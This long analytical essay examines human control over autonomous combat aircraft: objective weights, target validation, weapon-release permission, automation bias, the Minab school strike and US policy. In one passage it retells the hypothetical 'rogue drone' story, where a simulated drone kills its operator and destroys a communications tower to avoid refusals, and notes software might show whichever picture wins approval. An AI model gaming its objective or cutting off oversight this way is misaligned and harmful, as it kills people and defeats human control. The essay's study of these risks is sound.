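Anyone who can reassign aircraft 2 from the launcher by changing a weight shares the right to set objectives. The commander has the best claim to that right and knows what the port is worth, but is unlikely to know what a weight of 0.55 does. A mission planner can learn what the weight does, but may have to guess the port's value. The programmer probably chose the default weight months earlier, without knowing about this mission. The vendor can change that default in an update, perhaps because the new value improved results in another mission.

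Anduril's Lattice software already splits an operator's intent into separate tasks for a team of aircraft, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design I* (2026). Lattice proposes actions but can't authorise lethal force by itself. Shield AI's Hivemind also works from an operator's intent, and its independent monitors keep the aircraft's behaviour within preset bounds, as the hard limits do in the invented mission.

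Keeping a human in charge of lethal force is a real safeguard, but it gives that person little control over the effects of the weights, because a flight lead can approve or refuse only the proposals that reach the screen. If the software has already sent aircraft 2 back to its search because of the weights, it may never propose a shot at the launcher, and the flight lead may not realise there was a choice.

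The Lieber Institute reports that an Anduril jet switched software in mid-air in February 2026 and completed identical mission points before and after the change. This is good evidence that the two software packages can carry out the same instructions, but it doesn't show that they would make the same choice between circling and searching when their instructions allow either. An air force that swaps software between flights could therefore change its objectives slightly without anyone deciding to.

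Search would give aircrew much of the say in setting objectives. He thinks the people who fight should define what is valuable about these aircraft, and combat crews should make the final decision on how to classify the software's tasks by risk. Crews are well placed to judge risk in the air, but a flight lead may know nothing about the ships and shouldn't have to guess how many square kilometres of search a launcher is worth to the people unloading them.

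A better arrangement would let the commander decide the trade-offs without setting the numerical weights. Before the mission, the planner could run the software through a dozen situations like the one at minute 20 and show the commander what the aircraft did in each. The commander might reply, "Stay with a launcher even if it means giving up most of the search." The planner would then adjust the weights until the software behaved that way. Vendors would have to disclose their defaults and give notice before changing them. Running and reviewing the tests would take up some of the 72 hours in which a headquarters plans a mission, and a dozen situations wouldn't cover everything. But the commander would have seen some of the choices in advance, and the planner would have a decision to work from.

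### A missing corner and a rogue drone

Search gives a hypothetical example of how a small change to an order can go wrong. An aircraft is flying a routine combat patrol when one corner of its area becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route with little thought. For the software, the number of options grows sharply, and it may cut the corner to cover more ground instead of following the boundary.

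Suppose that, in the invented mission, a square of 10 by 10 kilometres at one corner of the search area is closed. Following the new boundary around the square takes 20 kilometres, and flying straight across it takes about 14. If the planner has entered the closure as a hard limit, the aircraft will go around, or stay further inside the search area and leave a little ground unwatched. If the closure is entered as a penalty, the aircraft will fly straight across whenever saving about 6 kilometres is worth more than the penalty.

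How much this matters depends on why the corner was closed. If friendly artillery is firing through it, no saving justifies going in. If another aircraft is already searching there, a brief crossing at a different height might do no harm. A pilot told only that the corner was closed would ask why or assume the worst. The software has only the coordinates unless someone also sends the reason in a form it can use.

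Search writes that, under present guidance, such behaviour would lead to a change in Air Force-wide rules, an amendment to one aircraft's manual, or no fix at all. He wants a single manual for supervising this kind of software, whichever aircraft it flies. Whether the flight lead should let the aircraft carry on in the meantime falls under the right to intervene.

The best-known story about a badly chosen objective is hypothetical, though many people thought it described a real test. In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. Its operator sometimes refused permission to attack, which deprived it of points, so it killed the operator. When its trainers deducted points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to send the refusals. Demarest (2023) reports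 in *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* that, after the story spread, an Air Force spokesperson said the service had never run such a simulation and called it a "hypothetical thought experiment".

The story illustrates the difference between a penalty and a hard limit, though it can't show how likely such behaviour is, because nobody tested it. The imaginary trainers penalised one way around the operator, and the drone found another with a smaller penalty. In the invented mission, the aircraft must not fire if its flight lead doesn't respond, so it would gain nothing by cutting off contact. That rule wouldn't remove every bad incentive. If the score counted destroyed launchers, for instance, the software could still raise its score by sending the flight lead whichever picture was most likely to win approval.

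### Synthesized command

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that engineers should build the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as constraints and weights that apply throughout the mission. They argue that a human who approves only the final strike comes in too late, because algorithms have already positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Approving every earlier step would lose the speed that makes the software useful.

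Their model borrows from signal processing. It sorts the software's behaviour, A(f), by frequency f, or how quickly each part of the behaviour changes. Commander's intent, policy and long-term objectives change slowly and so have low frequencies, while reactions to local events have high ones. Applying a weighting function, W(f), to A(f) gives S(f), the behaviour the aircraft actually shows. The weighting preserves the slow part and strengthens or weakens the fast part to suit the circumstances. They also want to use fuzzy logic, which allows degrees between yes and no, so that human and machine can each have a share of control at any moment.

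Annett and Giordano are right that late approval can be hollow, as the example of the launcher that never reaches the flight lead's screen shows. Their frequency model is less convincing, because how fast something changes is a poor guide to how much it matters. When a bus stops beside the launcher, the reason not to fire is new, local and sudden. The model would treat it as high-frequency, so a filter that damps quick reactions could damp the reaction to the bus. They could answer that W(f) should amplify such reactions, but someone would then have to list in advance which sudden events deserve it, which is the hard part of the problem with or without a frequency model.

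The article also uses symbols inconsistently. S(f) stands for the system's behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in the diagram's caption. The article describes no test of the model on an aircraft or in a simulator, so the model is better treated as a sketch.

Graded control fits some decisions better than others. A flight lead and the software can sensibly share the choice of a search pattern, but releasing a missile is a yes-or-no decision, and an investigator will want to know who permitted it. Annett and Giordano accept that authority would move from decisions during the mission to the design of the system, and say that responsibility should extend to that design. They don't specify who would approve W(f) or who could change it. Without those rules, their proposal could give engineers much of the right to set objectives, which is nearly the opposite of what they intend.

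### Orders in plain English

On 13 January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's spoken, typed or touch-screen orders into instructions for a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The group's director, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, wanted people to command in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is quite close to a list of goals, hard limits and ranked tasks.

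The Pentagon's earlier trials were much simpler. One put about a dozen autonomous boats through basic manoeuvres, and another used choreographed movements, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026).

The sample orders in the contest's guidance are more modest than Donovan's description. One places five craft in a diagonal formation. Another tells vehicles to hold position, save battery and wait for new orders unless a threat crosses a named line, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*. The second order leaves the software to determine what counts as a threat and how much battery it may use to hold position in a strong wind. Neither order gives a purpose, so software could carry out both perfectly without being able to tell that fuel trucks matter.

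The contest was to run for six months in five phases, and the later phases would cover searching for targets and eventually attacking them, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*. SpaceX and xAI, two of Elon Musk's companies, were reportedly working together on the entire project. OpenAI had a narrower role as a partner of other competitors. Its technology would only turn spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no role in operating the swarm or in targeting authority, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review (Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing*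 (2026)).

The Decoder reports that several defence officials also wanted to confine generative AI to translating commands. How strict this limit is depends on the command. Turning "craft one to five, diagonal formation" into digital form is close to clerical work, and a mistake would be easy to spot. Turning "keep missiles off the port" into instructions means choosing what to measure and how to weigh it, as the planner did for aircraft 2. A company that did only this translation would be making some of the most important choices in the mission. A rule that generative AI may only translate should therefore state which kinds of order it may translate without a person checking the result.

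Scout AI, an American start-up, has demonstrated a system with such a check. According to TechSpot, a person entered a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models about a tenth of that size aboard a ground vehicle and drones. The system then found a target and destroyed it with an explosive drone. The company says the commander had to approve the large model's plan before the model carried it out (Scout AI). This restores something like Kenney's letters, since the commander can see and correct the software's interpretation of the order. However, a plan doesn't necessarily show the weights behind it, and this one could change with the situation during the mission.

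In a separate Pentagon experiment on 8 January, called Swarm Forge, a human operator designated the targets and left the details to software from the company Auterion. Breaking Defense reports that one leader drone and three attack drones then struck three simulated tanks almost at once. The operator gave the software targets, which are much easier to translate than an objective.

The contest has taken longer than planned. On 19 November 2026, ten months after the launch, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish the results when the contest was complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement describes software for tasking, managing and understanding many kinds of vehicle, but names no winners and gives no error rates or examples of orders the entries handled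 well or badly. The most useful result would be how the software handled an order that stated a purpose and left the tasks open.

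## The right to validate targets

The right to validate targets is the authority to decide that attacking a particular thing would serve the commander's objective and be lawful under the rules of engagement, the orders on when, where and against whom a force may fight. In the invented hunt for missile launchers, a targeting officer in the air operations centre holds this right. The officer does not set the objective or fire the missile. If the officer validates the wrong target, everyone who acts afterwards can do their jobs correctly and still destroy it.

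### From a report to a target

American doctrine, chiefly the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting*, has four terms that outsiders tend to confuse. Nomination is a proposal to treat something as a target. Vetting is a check of the intelligence behind the proposal, including what the thing is and where it is. Validation is the targeting officer's decision on the proposal, which includes asking whether another unit or agency has a reason to object. Positive identification is reasonable certainty, just before an attack, that the object in view is the target the officer validated.

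At minute 20, aircraft 2 detects a long vehicle with a tube on its back near the village and sends a picture and a position to the operations centre. This is a good nomination, since the aircraft's task is to report such things, but the target may still fail vetting. An analyst may find the same vehicle in the same spot in a picture from three weeks ago, with grass growing round its wheels, and conclude that it is a decoy.

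If the launcher is real, it passes vetting but may fail validation. Its missiles may be unable to reach the port, so destroying it wouldn't serve the objective. It may be standing against the wall of the village clinic. Or an intelligence agency may be following it to find the depot where it reloads.

Suppose the officer validates the launcher at minute 24. A minute later it drives into a wood, and at minute 27 a vehicle of the same length comes out on the other side. The validation was correct, but the flight lead can't be reasonably certain that the second vehicle is the launcher rather than a timber lorry, so positive identification fails.

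The flight lead can identify the right vehicle after its validation has gone out of date. If a bus stops beside the launcher, the decision goes back to the officer who validated the target, because the officer weighed the risk to civilians without the bus. Permission to fire is a separate right from both identification and validation.

### Days or minutes

Staff have days to check a planned target but only minutes to check one that appears in flight. The extra time does not necessarily make planned targets safer, because the information about them may be old. The picture of a target that appears in flight is only seconds old, but nobody may know much about what lies outside it. Aircraft 2, for example, can photograph the launcher clearly without showing that the building behind it is a clinic.

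In August 2021, American forces watched a car in Kabul for hours, mistook an aid worker for a militant and killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, discusses that strike alongside the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. American forces misinterpreted live images in Kabul, while the Minab strike, by most accounts, relied on information that was years old.

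A validation should therefore expire. It might last a few minutes for a mobile launcher. For a building, it might last until someone has to check a new image, which could be the day before the strike.

### What the law requires

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires constant care to spare civilians. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but accepts the same standard through customary law and its own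 Law of War Manual.

The article requires diligence rather than success, so an officer who makes every feasible check and is still wrong hasn't necessarily broken it. Compliance therefore depends largely on which checks are feasible, and autonomous aircraft may change that.

In the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), the international lawyer Davit Khachatryan argues that autonomous wingmen will make the duty to verify targets stricter. What attackers must check depends on the information they can reasonably get in the time they have. An autonomous wingman can fly ahead, draw enemy fire and extend the reach of the pilot's sensors. This gives a pilot who would otherwise be dodging missiles time to reassess the situation, check for civilians and abort if necessary. Because the pilot has more time and better information, a mistake that used to be excusable may count as a lack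 of care.

The legal part of this argument is convincing, but the factual part is less certain because wingmen may also give the pilot more to check. If they stretch the available time from 60 seconds to 120 but raise the number of possible targets from one to four, the pilot has 30 seconds for each instead of 60. Khachatryan accepts that jamming and deception may corrupt what the wingmen send, and that pilots may trust a wingman too much because it has been right before. He wants anyone who claims that these aircraft improve precautions to prove it in trials with jamming, decoys and civilian traffic. That seems fair, and an air force shouldn't count the extra time as a precaution until it has run those trials.

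Khachatryan writes mostly about pilots, but the argument may be even stronger for a headquarters. A planner who can send a cheap unmanned aircraft to look at a building an hour before a strike will find it hard to claim that checking the target again wasn't feasible.

### How often a detector is right

Better sensors also produce more reports, and most of those reports can be wrong even if the detector is good. Suppose there are 1,000 vehicles in the search area and 10 of them are launchers. A detector finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. On average it flags 9.5 launchers and 49.5 other vehicles, so only about 16% of the flagged vehicles are launchers. A flight lead who has heard that the detector is "95% accurate" might well expect that share to be closer to 95%.

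The result comes from how rare launchers are. Before the detector flags anything, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 99. The detector is 19 times as likely to flag a launcher as to flag another vehicle (95% divided by 5%), so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 99. If a second source with the same error rates also flags the vehicle, and its errors are independent of the detector's, the odds rise by another factor of 19 to 361 to 99, a probability of about 78%.

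If the other source merely copies the detector, its agreement adds nothing. Partial copying is more common in real life, and it does more damage than one might expect:

| Sources that must flag a vehicle | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| Detector and an independent source | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Detector and a source that copies it one time in ten | 9.1 | 7.2 | 56% |
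| Detector and a source that copies it half the time | 9.3 | 26.0 | 26% |
| Detector and a source that always copies it | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

Requiring two flags means missing about one launcher in ten instead of one in twenty. Narrowing the search improves the odds without those extra misses. If intelligence narrows it to 100 vehicles that include all 10 launchers, a flag from the single detector is correct about 68% of the time, with no change to its software.

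Soldiers can mistake reports that influenced one another for independent evidence. In August 2009, Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts placed the enemy close by, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised the team to shoot, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. People who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy, so the intercepts may have influenced what the snipers and gunners reported. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

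Published figures for real targeting software are older and rougher than those in the table. According to Military Times, Pentagon data from a 2024 report showed that Maven, the department's main AI targeting system, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions such as poor weather. Newer software is probably much better. The figures also don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so they can't show what share of flagged vehicles would be real targets. An experimental US Air Force tool in 2021 was more worrying. It was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence, which would have misled an officer who relied on that rating.

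### Accepting the machine's suggestion

A human validator is a useful second source only if they actually check the target. In the table's terms, automation bias, the tendency to accept a suggestion because a machine made it, turns the validator into a source that copies.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people use advice from AI in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The participants had to identify aircraft, some with advice from a human analyst and some with advice from an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. The difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly tested also affected how much people relied on the advice. These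 results suggest that a short introductory course might make officers trust AI more without making them much better at spotting its errors. The participants were members of the public, though, and trained officers may behave differently.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated something closer to a real strike. Participants saw a quick series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian, then had to remember which was which and decide whether a simulated drone should fire. After each decision, a robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds about two thirds of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the level expected by chance.

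The task was deliberately hard, and a targeting officer can look at a picture for longer than the fraction of a second the participants had. But the participants had already decided before the robot gave its answer. Many people propose that an officer should form a view before seeing the software's answer. This experiment suggests that isn't enough.

*Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) discusses cases in which American Patriot air-defence batteries shot at friendly forces in combat. Patriot had a human in the loop, but the crews trusted it so much that in practice it worked as a fully autonomous weapon. Analysts of such accidents blamed automation bias, but also poor training, too little time and a weak understanding of the system. The paper sets three conditions for real control over robotic wingmen: the human must understand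 how the targeting system works, understand the situation and be able to question the machine's choice of target. None of these conditions is met when a tablet shows the operator only a red box and the word "launcher".

### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed at least 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or under, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian deaths and identified all 157 by name. The missiles were Tomahawks, which fly to a place that people have chosen beforehand. Because no autonomous aircraft had to find or recognise the target, the case is almost entirely about validation.

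The Pentagon hasn't published its findings, and much of the public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously, but several points are fairly well established. The building stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once belonged to it, but had been a school for more than a decade. A US official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault, and officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error about the target. In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the school building was the intended point of impact. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us", but there is strong evidence that it was.

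If the mission is right, the missiles worked as designed. They hit the building that people had chosen, so greater accuracy would have made no difference.

In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), a US official says an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but the information didn't reach the people who developed the target. The Decoder summarises reporting by Bloomberg and the Los Angeles Times on flaws in the target databases, which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees, and on a delayed move to a new database.

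Human reviewers should have had another chance to notice the school. Former military leaders interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said the base would have been a planned target on a list that the United States had built over decades. Reviewers would normally look at such a target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anybody did. New walls and a separate entrance were visible from above, and an internet search would have turned up the school.

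This resembles the last row of the table. Several people may have approved the target, but if they all relied on the same old database entry, their approvals added little evidence that the entry was correct. Checking it against an ordinary map or a recent photograph would have helped more than another approval.

Other claims are harder to assess:

- Warnings. Three sources told CNN that the target-development software had repeatedly warned users to check old intelligence again, and that people ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If this is true, the software did its part of the checking better than the humans did.
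- Staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut an office that worked on preventing civilian deaths. Wes Bryant, who used to work there, told the Associated Press that this stopped work on updating the list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. A former official blamed the cuts for the strike, but Bryant also said that the list had been out of date while he was there, so the problem was partly older.
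- Artificial intelligence. Albergotti's sources blamed human analysts and argued that AI would probably have caught the mistake. In September Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old imagery and staff cuts.

The two accounts of AI's role could both be true. Software may have played no part in putting the school on the target list, but may still have helped planners assemble so many targets that nobody checked each one properly. The US military said it struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks, an average of about one every three and a half minutes. That pace suggests reviews may have been rushed, but it isn't evidence of how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

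Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This seems right if the reports are accurate. The strike came on the first day of a war that the United States started, against a building that couldn't move, and the necessary check would have taken minutes. Forensic Architecture, a research group in London, also raises the duty to suspend an attack. Iranian media were reporting a strike on a school by about 1:47 p.m., and more missiles reportedly hit the area at about 2:30 p.m. It is unclear whether the news had reached anyone who could have stopped them.

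Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April, and an official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then came from the need to examine failures going back years. In October the Pentagon planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), and in November the Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. The delay affects targeting as well as accountability, because officers who validate targets today haven't seen the report and can't learn from it.

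### Targets within seconds

Software that proposes targets is already widely used. Palantir's Maven Smart System lets American staff plan a strike in one program in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Albergotti, it can suggest targets and help rank them, and it uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

Israel used such tools on a large scale in Gaza. One, the Gospel, searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment and recommends targets to a human analyst. Another, Lavender, listed tens of thousands of men as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine *+972* in 2024 that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name from Lavender, mainly to check that it belonged to a man. The Israeli military said that the software was only a tool and that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers'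 account is accurate, a person approved every target but often did little to check it.

*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) reports on a faster kind of tool that uses software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves. It also notes continuing concern about the agents' power and who governs them. The tool's usefulness depends heavily on what happens after it proposes a target. If it proposes one every ten seconds and an officer needs five minutes to check each, an hour produces 360 proposals and 12 checks. The headquarters then needs 30 officers to keep up. Otherwise, it must leave most proposals unread or, dangerously, let one officer approve all 360.

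Three witnesses raised this problem before the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI in Ukraine had cut some decisions from hours to minutes, and doubted that one person supervising several systems could spot a wrong recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speeds make it difficult to tell whether anyone exercised real judgement before a strike.

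Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate paid too much attention to how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask whether the system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. If a system relies on statistical inference, a small change in its input can produce a very different output. His correction is helpful because a tool that only suggests targets could influence thousands of strikes, yet it isn't autonomous in the usual sense and isn't the main subject of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on human judgement, which deals with weapons.

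None of the witnesses had to say what a headquarters should do when the enemy uses such tools too. Speed has military value, and in the invented mission a launcher that escapes may kill people at the port. But AI could also check targets quickly, as well as propose them. The Los Angeles Times reported that some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a human. At Minab that might have saved more than 150 lives. A sensible rule would let software propose only as many targets as the staff can properly check, without limiting how many possible errors it can flag.

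### Who should hold the right

A person should hold the right to validate targets, as with any right to kill. In most cases that person should be a targeting officer in the operations centre, who can check maps, older images and other agencies' files, and can ask a lawyer.

This arrangement can be too slow for a mobile launcher. The officer could instead validate a class of targets before take-off, such as "launchers of this model, inside the search area, more than 3 kilometres from the village, until minute 90". The flight lead would then only have to identify the vehicle and confirm that it fits the description. This works well in empty desert, where the officer can judge the likely risk to civilians in advance. This approval would not cover the launcher at minute 20, which is too close to the village and needs a separate decision.

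Another exception might be a launcher that is raising its missile to fire. This is strong new evidence that the vehicle is neither a decoy nor a timber lorry, and the flight lead can see the movement as well as anyone. An air force could reasonably let the flight lead validate that target, provided a written rule allows it and the target is away from civilians.

In both cases, aircraft 2 proposes the target and a person validates it, so the two roles are separate, as they should be. This separation isn't sufficient if the officer sees only the picture and label that aircraft 2 sent, because the officer's judgment is then partly a copy of the aircraft's. The table shows how quickly copying destroys the value of a second opinion. The validator should therefore have to use at least one source that the proposer did not, such as an older image, a map or another aircraft's sensor, and name it in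 the record. A second AI model could be that source if it has different training data and doesn't see the first model's answer.

The officer and the software will sometimes disagree. Holbrook's participants mostly deferred to a robot that was guessing, so an officer who has rejected a target should be able to approve it only on new evidence, not because the software repeats its claim. This rule should hold even if the launcher escapes before new evidence arrives.

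## The right to release weapons

The right to release weapons is the authority to let an aircraft fire a particular weapon at a particular target, or at any target of a stated class. In the invented mission, the flight lead holds this right, so aircraft 2 has to wait for the lead's permission to fire even after the launcher has been validated and positively identified.

A separate permission to fire makes sense because it can be wrong to shoot at a valid target at a particular moment, and the reasons can change within seconds. The launcher may be driving away from the village, and waiting two minutes would put the houses out of danger. Aircraft 2 may have only one missile left, with a warhead large enough to bring down the clinic. Another of the four aircraft may be about to cross the missile's path.

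### Three forms of permission

When a human must approve each shot, the software proposes a target and a weapon, then waits. The flight lead sees a recent picture of one vehicle and decides whether to fire on it. If the flight lead doesn't answer, the aircraft doesn't fire. This form of control gives the human better information than any other, but the information is still slightly old. If the picture takes two seconds to arrive and the flight lead takes eight to decide, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour has moved about 110 metres since the picture was taken.

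With a veto, the software warns the human and then fires after a set time, say ten seconds, unless the human stops it. The screen may look the same as it does under approval, but the software now treats no response as consent. Suppose the software announces 20 shots during a battle, and the flight lead is too busy flying to look at four of them in time. The aircraft would not fire those four if it needed approval, but under a veto it fires four missiles at targets that no person has checked. A simple log would look the same as if the flight lead had studied and accepted all four.

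A human who gives advance permission allows the aircraft to fire at anything of a stated class, inside a stated area and until a stated time, without further approval. At that point the human can have intelligence about the area and the software's test results, but can't know which vehicles the aircraft will meet or who will be standing beside them.

Pilots have long worked under similar permissions. In NATO air defence, "weapons free" means crews may shoot at anything they haven't identified as friendly, and "weapons tight" means they may shoot only at what they have identified as hostile. A crew with either permission still checks each aircraft and can hold fire if something seems wrong, but no person makes that check if software receives the same permission.

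An order can validate a class of targets in advance, which still leaves the flight lead to approve each shot, or it can give advance permission to fire on them, which removes the flight lead from the decision. The two are easy to confuse because both can describe the targets in the same words, so an order should state which it grants.

Advance permission also covers an unknown number of shots. Suppose the software wrongly fires at one in every thousand harmless vehicles it meets. If the four aircraft meet 500 harmless vehicles during the mission, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. Errors may also cluster, because all four aircraft run the same software and will probably misidentify the same lorry. The person who grants advance permission should therefore limit the number of missiles as well as the area and the time.

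### "Live, live, die"

In 2022, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a planner at US Air Force headquarters, imagined a pilot sorting possible targets for a drone with the words "live, live, die", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. The Air Force was still working out what its CCAs should do, but Kunkel promised that a person would consent before an aircraft released a lethal weapon.

Major General R. Scott Jobe, who then ran plans and requirements at Air Combat Command, was less exact. He first said he expected "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future" and then spoke of a human "in or on the loop". A human on the loop needs only the power to veto a shot, whereas a human in the loop must approve each one. In Jobe's example, the pilot gives approval by picking out a track and having the CCA engage it, as if the drone were an extra weapons bay on the pilot's jet. He added that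 some electronic or cyber attacks might also need a human's consent, because they can do as much harm as a missile if they go wrong.

Officials still make much the same promise. Aerospace America reports that Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command told a 2026 aviation conference in San Diego that software can identify threats and recommend attacks, but operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the release. One person would then do two jobs that the invented mission splits between the targeting officer and the flight lead. This is more reasonable in air combat than in a hunt for launchers, where the target may be next to a school.

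Major Trent McMullen's test team at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida requires the software on its unmanned jets to request permission before every simulated shot, even when the software learned its tactics by trial and error in training. The team flies two XQ-58s, which are roughly the size of a CCA. In a recent trial, an F-15E and an F-16 worked with both of them in a two-against-two fight beyond visual range.

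The trial is useful evidence that engineers can put a permission step around software whose tactics nobody wrote down, but weaker evidence that the step is an effective check. The trial was mainly about pilots' workload and awareness, and it produced advice on how a cockpit should display the software's planned actions. The published account has no figures for how often pilots refused a request or wrongly approved one.

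### The first missile launches

Autonomous aircraft have also fired real missiles. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) compares the first two cases, one Turkish and one Australian, and Aviation Today reports the first American launch.

| Aircraft | Who found the target | Who gave consent | What the published accounts leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kızılelma, 30 November 2025 | The aircraft, with its own radar | Probably a crew member in an accompanying F-16, but this is an inference | Who chose the target, and whether the software could have fired without consent |
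| MQ-28 Ghost Bat, late 2025 | The crew of an F/A-18F Super Hornet | An operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft | What the operator saw and how long the decision took |
| YFQ-44A, announced 15 July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Who chose the target and who permitted the shot |

The Australian test is the clearest example of the right to release weapons in practice. The Super Hornet's crew detected, identified and tracked a target drone and sent the data to the other two aircraft. The Ghost Bat manoeuvred into position by itself and fired when the operator on the Wedgetail gave permission. That operator had taken charge of the Ghost Bat beforehand and, unlike the Super Hornet's pilot, was not also flying a fighter.

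The Kızılelma guided its missile with its own radar, whereas the Ghost Bat depended on another aircraft's sensors. The Strategist considers it most unlikely that the Turkish aircraft also decided to shoot, because the manufacturer, Baykar, and the Turkish air force would have wanted tight control over a first test. Baykar wants the aircraft eventually to patrol and intercept by themselves in designated airspace, and to make the decision to launch. This would be permission given in advance and limited mainly by area, and it could be safe or reckless depending on who else might fly there.

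The only public information about who authorised the American launch, over the Mojave Desert, is a general assurance that human operators authorise the use of force. The YFQ-42A has since launched the same type of missile. The tests show that an autonomous aircraft can launch a missile and, in the Australian case, wait for permission from another aircraft. But whoever approved these shots almost certainly knew beforehand what would be in the air over the test range, so the tests did not involve a decision about an unexpected object.

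### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each shot, so it is looser than Borger told the San Diego audience, which heard that humans must remain in control of lethal decisions. A commander who studies a patch of sea and the software's test results, then grants advance permission for two hours, has clearly exercised some judgment, but whether the level was appropriate is open to argument.

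American diplomats have defended the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" by arguing that no single level suits every weapon. They are right that a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles needs a different rule from an aircraft near a village. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic objects, also fairly, that the directive has never made clear what an appropriate level is. The Pentagon could meet both points by stating which form of permission it requires for each aircraft and kind of target. Until it does, the Air Force's practice of asking a person for permission before each shot is largely its own choice.

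Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. It classifies weapons by who selects the target:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once somebody has activated it, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator can override it.
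- A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

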